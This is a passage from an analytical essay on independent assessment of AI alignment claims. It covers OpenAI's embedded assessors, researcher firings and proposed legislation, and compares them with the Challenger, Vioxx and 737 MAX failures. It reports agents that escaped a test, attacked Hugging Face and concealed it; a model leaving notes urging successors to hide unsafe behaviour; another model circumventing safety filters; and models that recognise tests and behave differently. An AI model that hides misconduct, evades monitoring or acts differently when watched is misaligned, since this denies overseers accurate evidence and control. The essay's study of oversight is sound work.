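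OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigate. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also tried to hide what they had done that summer. Their apparent motive is less alarming than a wish to do harm, but agents that escape a test and hide what they did are still working against their developer's intentions.

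The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Reading 70,000 messages or files at 30 seconds each would take about 580 hours, while three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144. The team therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The outside investigators added a great deal to what the public knew about the attack, but they could not check all the evidence themselves.

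OpenAI has also shelved a model because of its own tests, according to a September 2026 Reuters report citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. On this account, OpenAI accepted a bad result, unlike Thiokol's managers, who overruled their engineers the night before Challenger's launch.

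One cancelled release is limited evidence, because OpenAI made the decision under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack. Withholding a model from customers also does not remove every risk. The agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, and a company can keep using a model internally after deciding not to sell it.

### The September pledges

That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded assessors, outsiders who would work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same on 12 September.

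METR wrote in October that an assessor studying an unreleased model should ideally be able to use the developer's code and computing systems much as an employee with similar questions would. This access would include the model's training code and the company's simulation tools.

Tests of a finished model may come too late to reveal some problems, which is one reason to examine its training. An essay among Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* argues that such tests will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. It says assessors should also examine earlier versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used to train it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo plans to sell or provide such assessments, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that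 OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during its training, to leave notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone who tested only the final model might never have seen those notes.

Reuters reported in October that AI companies feared embedded staff might take proprietary information to competitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The concern is reasonable because the same few organisations assess several developers. METR, for instance, has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. But a company can also cite the risk of leaks as a respectable reason to withhold evidence that embarrasses it.

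On 22 September, OpenAI named four areas it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle is that a company should have time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its users, since they may need to know at once.

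A trial by METR and Redwood that summer had already shown how publication rights could limit an assessment. Their researchers saw OpenAI's internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. They were always accompanied and used devices that stayed on the premises. OpenAI received the full report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. METR and Redwood both said they expected future assessments to be more transparent.

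### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that the company said it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really dismissed for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

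OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. It said an investigation had found violations of clear rules on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three fired researchers had described in an open letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement, in which OpenAI also said it was about to finish its contracts with outside assessors.

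The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. OpenAI gave no details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private, and the former employees could not point to a written explanation. An employer may legitimately dismiss someone for leaking secrets, even to a body that is investigating the employer. But an embedded assessor relies on employees to explain what the records mean, and those employees need to know which conversations are safe. Wang and her colleagues warned that the firings would frighten others into silence, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Some of Boeing's authorised representatives had been similarly afraid to report undue pressure.

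### The November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four outside organisations. Each has a different task:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access it will have |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, saved versions from training, training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
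| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and its monitoring system | For that run, saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, for use with Goodfire's own analysis software |

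In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. This matters for alignment because the model may learn to earn reward without doing what its developer wanted.

Apollo's task comes closest to testing an alignment claim as a whole. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four statements that six Apollo researchers will examine over four months: that OpenAI's training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that if a model did reason its way towards subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

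The last statement affects how much the two before it are worth. Suppose that the checks would catch subversion with probability *d* if it occurred, and that they never raise a false alarm. When they find nothing, the odds that the model has attempted subversion should fall, as follows:

odds after the check = odds before × (1 − *d*)

If *d* is 0.9, a clean record cuts the odds to a tenth of what they were. If *d* is 0.2, it cuts them only to four-fifths, so it is very weak evidence. Korbak's warning about losing sight of the agents' reasoning is therefore relevant to every other test.

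METR may set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selected and the access it agreed to. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that this work will be less extensive than METR proposed in October. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is awkward for an assessor to criticise a client that might buy it.

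### Employees, secrets and publication

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, with access that the announcement calls "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

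Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and office space. Working unpaid removes one motive to please OpenAI, but an assessor that depends on a developer's permission may still hesitate to offend it, and the two organisations have yet to negotiate the details of a larger assessment they intend to carry out in early 2027. OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which Brundage and colleagues recommend when people move between assessors and developers.

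Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Under a similar rule for Apollo, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. This is better than the summer trial, in which METR and Redwood could not independently reveal OpenAI's redactions. Readers may still have to trust the assessor, instead of the developer, when they cannot see the evidence for a conclusion.

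A stricter limit applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one, but may not publish any results about it. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so the limit keeps part of the most relevant evidence from the public. If OpenAI shelved a model because it behaved badly, an assessor under this rule could not publish its results about that model. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the organisation whose claims are in question, much as NASA's technical authorities answer to the agency's Administrator.

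Apollo also faces limits on whom it can interview. It may suggest employees, but OpenAI selects them. If someone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might well deter an employee with a complaint against a manager.

A further rule, called attestation, applies to what Apollo learns in interviews. Suppose an engineer says that colleagues switched off a monitor during part of a training run. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence, such as a gap in the records. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the assessment, but cannot repeat the claim. The rule has some merit, because people misremember things and formal confirmation makes the company answerable for what it says. But it also gives OpenAI control over evidence that exists only in its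 employees' memories.

These terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Such messages can matter a great deal, as Merck's emails and Boeing's meeting minutes did. An assessor who can examine a model and its training data but not the staff's discussions could find a fault without learning whether anyone had already noticed it.

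Mother Jones objects that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not decide so much of what assessors examine or offer each of them different terms. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements confirm the main restrictions. Apollo Research had itself asked for more in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, published on 1 October, which called for "persistent, deep access".

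OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, said assessors were receiving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary pact between AI companies and the US government. Mowshowitz notes that the company did not mention Altman's September pledge, and fears it is retreating to a weaker promise. But he welcomes the programme because OpenAI accepted it voluntarily and the assessors are credible.

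Both of Mowshowitz's points seem right. OpenAI has not yet given outsiders the same access as employees, but it has let them examine training as well as finished models. It has also allowed at least two outsiders to describe the restrictions, though its 2025 contract extracts had treated such terms as confidential.

### What Anthropic has opened to outsiders

Anthropic made the pledge before OpenAI did, and some outside work on the company is already public. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development. According to NPR, the report made people in the field worry about how close the leading companies were to building more powerful models without human help. Such a report is useful to outsiders partly because it can alarm them, which a company has less reason to do in its own announcements.

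The assessment dealt mainly with the pace of Anthropic's research, so it does not replace a check on whether Claude is aligned. Meeting the September pledge would require letting assessors pursue a question anywhere inside the company, including into training and internal use.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI in the same week that OpenAI announced its four assessors. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The number of incidents is hard to interpret without information on how serious each one was.

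OpenAI had described its culture very differently in its October reply to the dismissed researchers. It said that critical debate about safety took place every day and was essential to making the right decisions. A lawsuit can test such statements. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the state could demand the internal messages that OpenAI's invited assessors are not allowed to read.

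## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

In all three cases the maker produced most of the evidence, and the people who judged it lacked something important:

| Case | Who produced the evidence | Who judged it | What the judges lacked | What exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Thiokol's engineers | Thiokol's managers, then NASA's | An analysis of temperature across all flights; the senior officials also never heard the engineers' objection | The loss of the shuttle and a public inquiry |
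| Vioxx | Merck | The FDA, and doctors who read the published results | A placebo-controlled trial designed to measure heart risk; doctors also lacked three of the heart attacks | A trial Merck ran for another purpose, then lawsuits |
| 737 MAX | Boeing's engineers | Boeing employees acting for the FAA, and the FAA itself | At the FAA, the test pilot's slow response and, in some offices, news of the redesign | Two crashes and the inquiries that followed |

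Secrecy explains only some of the missing evidence, because some of it was never gathered. The FDA knew about all the heart attacks in VIGOR but had no trial that could show what caused them, and nobody at NASA or Thiokol had analysed the temperature data.

### What the cases share

Warnings became weaker as people passed them on. Thiokol's 18-page briefing on O-ring damage shrank to one page that left out temperature, and Boeing's representatives did not tell the FAA that a test pilot had reacted slowly. AI developers also filter what leaves the company. After last summer's trial assessment, for instance, OpenAI received the full report and the public got a summary.

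It is harder to know whether warnings also weaken as they pass from an AI company's safety researchers to its executives. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points to researchers who left AI companies and complained that products had taken priority over safety. But a researcher might also resign because the executives heard the warning and disagreed with it.

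Boeing made MCAS stronger after analysing a weaker version. The other two cases fit this pattern of changing a product after analysing it only loosely. The boosters and Vioxx stayed the same, but NASA launched in colder weather than ever before, and doctors prescribed Vioxx to people with worse heart health than the patients in the VIGOR trial. AI development clearly fits the pattern. Brundage and colleagues report that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors the access to reassess them.

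NASA and Merck also explained anomalies away. NASA kept flying with eroded O-rings because the rings had held so far, and Merck credited naproxen with preventing heart attacks. AI developers offer reassuring explanations too. When Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters, it concluded that the model was only trying to finish a user's task. That may well be right. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. But Merck's theory was also reasonable, and it lasted for years because nobody ran a trial that could refute it. An AI developer's explanation deserves more trust if the developer can say what result would change its mind.

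Finally, the people who objected often depended on those they were checking. Boisjoly worked for the managers who overruled him, and Boeing paid the representatives who judged its designs. Vioxx is a weaker example, because the FDA's sceptical reviewers did not work for Merck. AI companies employ their own safety researchers, so the same dependence exists. It is less clear whether these companies punish dissent, since OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed disagree about why they were dismissed.

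Barkett and colleagues say that people who urge caution in AI now have to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers did. They support this mainly with earlier writing about AI races, not with the record of any particular release. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample. They admit that their evidence fits both companies drifting towards failure and companies learning under difficult conditions.

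The paper suggests that a company that is learning would revise its safety policies when new safety evidence appears, whereas one that is drifting would loosen them in response to competition. It leaves the study of this to future researchers, and acknowledges that people in AI discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. This is a real difference, though NASA's managers thought they had a strong safety culture shortly before the Columbia disaster.

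### No agreed measurement of alignment

In each of the earlier cases, the manufacturer could have run a test that would have largely settled the question. Thiokol could have tested a joint at the forecast temperature. Merck could have run a placebo-controlled trial large enough to measure heart attack risk. Boeing could have put airline pilots in a simulator with a faulty sensor and timed their responses.

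Nobody knows how to do the same for alignment. A developer can count how often a model deceives its testers in a thousand scenarios, but an alignment claim also covers situations nobody has tested, including those in which the model could get away with deception. Mallen told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of agents working together.

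*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a regulator approve advanced AI models much as the FAA approves aircraft designs. One of the main obstacles it identifies is that someone would have to write a complete list of requirements for a safe release, then devise a reliable experiment for each one.

An AI developer can therefore be wrong about alignment without hiding anything, and an outsider with full access might make the same mistake. This weakens the precedent, because an outsider with the right files and enough money could have found the O-ring problem or the flaw in MCAS. It also makes the developer's own assurance less valuable. Judging what a model would do in an untested situation leaves much more room for wishful thinking than reading a stopwatch, so a company that wants to release the model should not be the only one to make that judgement.

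### Models that recognise a test

An O-ring that leaks in the cold will leak whether or not anyone is testing it, but a language model can detect clues that it is being tested and may then behave differently.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well AI models can tell tests from ordinary use. The researchers, some of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 746 transcripts of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product. They chose the questions separately for each model, because a question that worked well for one could work badly for another. A transcript's score was the share of answers that called it a test.

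The researchers summarised the results with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. The 12 models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The top scorer was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, so today's models may well do better.

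The experiment shows that models can recognise many tests when asked, but it does not show that they think about this unprompted or act on it. The real conversations came from public sources and may not resemble a company's actual traffic. The scores also depended partly on which model wrote the transcript, which can distort comparisons between models.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model misbehaved more when they removed its awareness of being tested. Anthropic found the same after suppressing internal activity related to this awareness in a model that had hardly ever misbehaved in its tests. Such interventions might disturb more than a model's awareness of tests, but both results suggest that tests can overstate how well a model will behave elsewhere. Tests can also understate it. Li and colleagues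 point out that a model may misbehave because it has recognised a simulation in which its actions have no consequences.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether an advanced model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

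This problem affects inside and outside testers alike, so it weakens the case for simply repeating a developer's tests elsewhere. It also makes records of how a model behaves in real use more valuable, but outsiders can rarely see those records unless the developer gives them access.

### Checks that go out of date

An airliner's approved design changes slowly, but an AI model, the software around it and the ways people use it can all change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

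A small update can have large consequences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses MCAS alongside the trading firm Knight Capital, which installed new software on seven of its eight servers in August 2012. Old code on the eighth server sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. An auditor who examined only the new code would have missed the danger.

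Outside assessors already have too little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed to spend five business days on OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four, NPR reports. Under a standard that several assessors have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A one-off approval, like an aircraft's type certificate, is therefore a poor precedent for AI. But this doesn't justify relying on the developer alone, because its own tests go out of date just as quickly.

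### Learning from accidents

Aviation and medicine became safer partly by counting accidents and injuries. Regulators grounded the MAX after two of the aircraft crashed, and Merck withdrew Vioxx after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. New laws have often followed disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

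A sufficiently bad AI failure might not allow this kind of learning. Barkett and colleagues warn that its effects could be irreversible, or its causes too obscure to work out.

Smaller failures still provide some evidence. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites Stanford University's count of AI incidents, which rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. But we can't calculate an incident rate from that count without knowing how much people used the systems. Many of the harms the paper describes, such as dangerous advice to children and fraud by faked video call, are also weak evidence of whether a model would covertly work against its developer. The attack on Hugging Face is closer to what an alignment claim rules out.

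Aviation's methods of learning from crashes are a poor guide to AI's worst risks, because it may be impossible to fix the problem after a failure. This strengthens the case for checking AI systems before release.

### The objection from selection

Challenger, Vioxx and the 737 MAX are famous because they failed. Barkett and colleagues also used famous disasters, and they acknowledge that such cases show how these dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure".

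Defenders of delegation can point to a very good safety record. According to *Certified Safe*, only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010, in a system with more than ten million flights a year. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, reports that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. If the FAA took back all the certification work, the people checking a design might understand it less well.

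The objection also applies to the shared mechanisms, since they may be just as common in organisations whose products are safe. Let *M* be one of them, such as warnings that weaken on the way up, and let *F* be a disastrous failure. Finding *M* in an organisation multiplies the odds of *F* by

P(*M* | *F*) / P(*M* | no *F*)

Finding the mechanism at an AI company multiplies the odds of disaster by its frequency among failures divided by its frequency among successes. Suppose it appears in every failure. If it also appears in 90 percent of successes, finding it raises the odds by only 11 percent, but if it appears in 10 percent of successes, the odds rise tenfold. The three cases provide no data on how often it appears in successes. NASA and Thiokol mistakenly left out the successes the night before Challenger's launch, when they compared only the flights with damaged O-rings and ignored the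 flights without damage.

The airline record does not settle the matter either. It covers flights by American airlines, so it leaves out the 346 people who died in crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia on an aircraft model the FAA had certified. It also stops before January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. That collision had nothing to do with delegated certification. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and accident investigators all affect the death toll, so we can't use it to isolate the effect of letting manufacturers' employees approve designs.

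A fair comparison would begin with every aircraft design approved in a given period, whether or not it later failed. Researchers would record which findings the FAA had delegated, look for the same mechanisms in good and bad designs, and compare the number of serious flaws. They would also have to allow for the FAA's policy of delegating routine work and keeping novel work for itself, which could make delegation look safer than it is.

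Showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 delegated designs has a deadly flaw would require about 300 designs without one, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. Manufacturers do not design that many new airliners. There are more new drugs, but drug companies run most of the trials on which approval depends, so few independently tested drugs are available for comparison.

The FAA's week-by-week comparison of its own final checks with Boeing's is the nearest thing to a fair test of delegation. The similar results are evidence in favour of delegation, though checking that an aircraft matches its design is easier than judging whether the design is safe. The comparison was also much better than the FAA's earlier effort. When the agency tried to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again in August 2023, its decision on the 787 rested on only three inspections, according to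 the inspector general's findings described by View from the Wing.

A critic of self-certification can accept all of this and still argue that a good average is not enough when a single failure would be intolerable. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the models that developers approve on their own evidence would cause an irreversible catastrophe. Over 30 releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

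1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26 percent

If outside assessors caught half of the dangerous models, the chance would fall to about 14 percent.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the true risk is one in a million, or if outsiders miss whatever insiders miss, outside checks would add cost and delay for little benefit. The selection objection defeats the claim that self-certification usually fails, but it does not show that self-certification is good enough for a product whose first serious failure could leave no chance to recover.

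### How others use the precedents

Many writers on AI cite aviation and medicine as examples to follow. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, say that Boeing would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural problem was ready to fly, and that drug companies do not have the final say over their trials. Both points are formally correct, but the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it what was wrong with MCAS. Freedman also has an interest in the argument, because he runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI.

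Freedman and Hadfield add that the public knows about last summer's AI hacking incidents only because the companies involved disclosed them. That is true of Anthropic, which searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three companies. It is less clearly true of OpenAI, because Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely source.

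Williams and Scurrell say that aviation "rejects manufacturer self-attestation", which is hard to reconcile with the 87 percent of MAX certification plans that the FAA delegated to Boeing. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, cites drug trials as a case in which companies are not allowed to evaluate their own risks. The FDA does decide independently whether to approve a drug, but the company usually designs and runs the trials, as happened with Vioxx.

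*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation treats a design as unacceptable until someone demonstrates otherwise, whereas AI developers can deploy a system and assemble the evidence when someone questions it. This overstates the difference for the largest developers, which publish system cards with their new models, but they don't need an American regulator to accept those cards before a release.

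Brundage and colleagues hold up aviation's overlapping safeguards as a model for AI, but they use the Boeing 737 MAX to argue against letting companies certify themselves.

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues against the remedy that Freedman and others propose. He compares independent AI auditors to the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to packages of risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies were separate from the banks and had government approval, but the banks paid them and could switch to a more compliant competitor. Scholl does not dispute what happened at Boeing or Merck, but his example shows that an outside evaluator can be as compromised as a company's own employee.

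## Which of these reforms could work for AI alignment claims?

Because outside evaluators can also be compromised, a useful reform has to specify who sees the evidence, who pays the evaluator and what happens when the results are bad. Several reforms that followed Challenger, Vioxx and the 737 MAX could become specific duties for AI developers, and some would help even though nobody can yet measure alignment.

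The most detailed American attempt is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It was still a proposal in December. Its heaviest duties would fall on companies that had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The risks it covers include one close to what an alignment claim rules out: a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage.

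### Registering tests in advance

Public registries made it harder for drug companies to hide a trial or change its purpose afterwards. An AI developer could likewise record each important test before running it, including the model version, the scenarios, the number of runs and the result that would count as a failure. It would then report every result, even for versions it never released.

Every attempt matters because developers test a model, retrain it and test again. Suppose a test catches a deceptive model 90 percent of the time, and that retraining changes nothing important. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the model passes at least once in *k* attempts is

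1 − 0.9^*k*

After ten attempts, the chance of at least one lucky pass is 65 percent. A system card that described only the last attempt would make a lucky pass look like good evidence.

Publishing the scenarios early could spoil them, since they might end up in a model's training data. A developer could instead publish a hash, a short code computed from the document containing the scenarios. If anyone altered the document, its hash would no longer match the published one. The developer could show the scenarios to an assessor immediately and to the public later.

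The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish, by the time it releases a model, the results of every catastrophic-risk assessment it carried out under its own safety framework. But the bill would not require developers to register assessments in advance, so a developer could see a bad result and then decide that the test had been an informal trial. The FDA has left its power to fine unused, but enforcement of the bill would not depend on a single agency, because state attorneys general could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day.

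### Transcripts and checkpoints

The FDA can repeat a drug company's analysis because it receives a record for each patient. For an AI model, the nearest equivalents are complete test transcripts, including the model's written reasoning, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saves during training. An assessor can read the transcripts to see whether the developer scored an evasive answer as honest. The assessor can also test the checkpoints to look for when an unwanted behavior appeared, and for signs that later training hid it instead of removing it.

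OpenAI has promised some of this material to some of its assessors. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give assessors access to the unredacted records, systems and staff "reasonably necessary" for an assessment. It does not mention transcripts or checkpoints, so a developer could dispute whether they are necessary. However, the assessor would have to describe any important limit on its access, and the government would receive its report at the same time as the developer.

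Trade secrets are a fair reason to keep material from the public and from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep it from an assessor bound to confidentiality. The FDA has long read companies' confidential data without publishing it. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive information, on the company's premises, and using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. METR had trouble with unreliable AI agents after the Hugging Face attack, which is a reason not to depend on such summaries for anything important.

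### When the model changes

Since the MAX crashes, manufacturers have had to tell the FAA about any change that materially alters information they gave earlier. AI models change so often that audits should also expire automatically. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one no longer holds.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor would have seven days to report that a change to a model had invalidated an earlier finding. The government could also order a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A Commerce Department official would write the criteria for that term, but each developer would apply them to its own models. Boeing described MCAS as an addition to an existing system to avoid closer examination, and an AI developer would have a similar reason to call a new round of training a minor update.

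The bill's examples of a substantial modification are a new way to customise a model, a new feature and the release of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). These all concern how people use the model, so further training that changed its behaviour without adding a feature might not count. Requiring a new review after a set amount of extra training would leave less to the developer's judgement.

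### Staff who disagree

Neither Boeing nor the FAA may now stop an authorised representative from talking to the agency's staff. An equivalent rule for AI would let safety researchers take a concern to an outside assessor or a regulator without asking permission. It could also require the company to include any unresolved objection in the recommendation that executives use to decide on a release. If Thiokol's signed recommendation to launch Challenger had included its engineers' objection, NASA's senior managers would have known that the company was divided.

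California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Federal protection is less certain. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with a section against retaliation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they later split the draft into 11 bills. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists nine sections of the FRONTIER Act, none of which covers retaliation.

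The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including employees, report a serious incident to the government in confidence. But confidentiality gives little protection to someone whose employer can guess who made the report. The three dismissals at OpenAI show why the rule should also protect ordinary conversations with assessors, which may begin long before anyone considers making a complaint.

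### Reporting incidents

The FDA learned more about harm from approved drugs once it could search health records itself. AI developers hold the equivalent records, so a regulator would first have to require developers to report what they find.

The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" after it had good reason to believe one had occurred. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so under this rule it would have had until 23 July to tell the government. California's SB 53 allows 15 days in most cases. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

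The FRONTIER Act's definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Some threshold is sensible, because reports of every lie told in a test would overwhelm the officials who read them. But developers would not have to report a series of small deceptions, even though it could be an early warning, as the first eroded O-rings were.

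A regulator could turn incident counts into rates by borrowing the method of Sentinel, the FDA's network of health records. It could send every developer the same query, such as how many agent sessions per million bypassed a permission check, and receive only the totals. But AI developers would be reporting on themselves, unlike Sentinel's insurers, who have no stake in the drug under investigation. Someone from outside would have to check that the developers had run the query properly.

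### Who can stop a release, and who pays?

The Columbia investigators wanted a technical authority with its own budget and the power to refuse a waiver. For AI, this would mean an assessor whose income did not depend on the developer. The developer would need the assessor's agreement before releasing a model and, as the Hugging Face attack showed, before using it internally.

The FRONTIER Act does not give assessors that power. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend work on the model or its use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order, so the burden of proof would fall on the side that wanted to stop, as it did on Thiokol's engineers.

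A government should have to justify shutting down part of a company's business. But the bill doesn't let the secretary suspend the model if the danger is serious without being imminent. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill and asked for powers to make companies close gaps earlier.

Developers would also hire their own assessors. The bill bars developers from tying payment for their annual compliance audit to its result, and the Commerce Department would write conflict-of-interest rules for the licensed organisations that do the deeper assessments. An assessor who writes a harsh report could still lose the next year's contract.

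### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment on industrial pollution gives unusually direct evidence about this problem. Many polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different way of choosing and paying the auditors.

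Each plant chose and paid its auditor, though the existing rules otherwise looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which the researchers estimated was less than a proper audit would cost at most plants. Some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

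The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose half of them for a new system with four changes:

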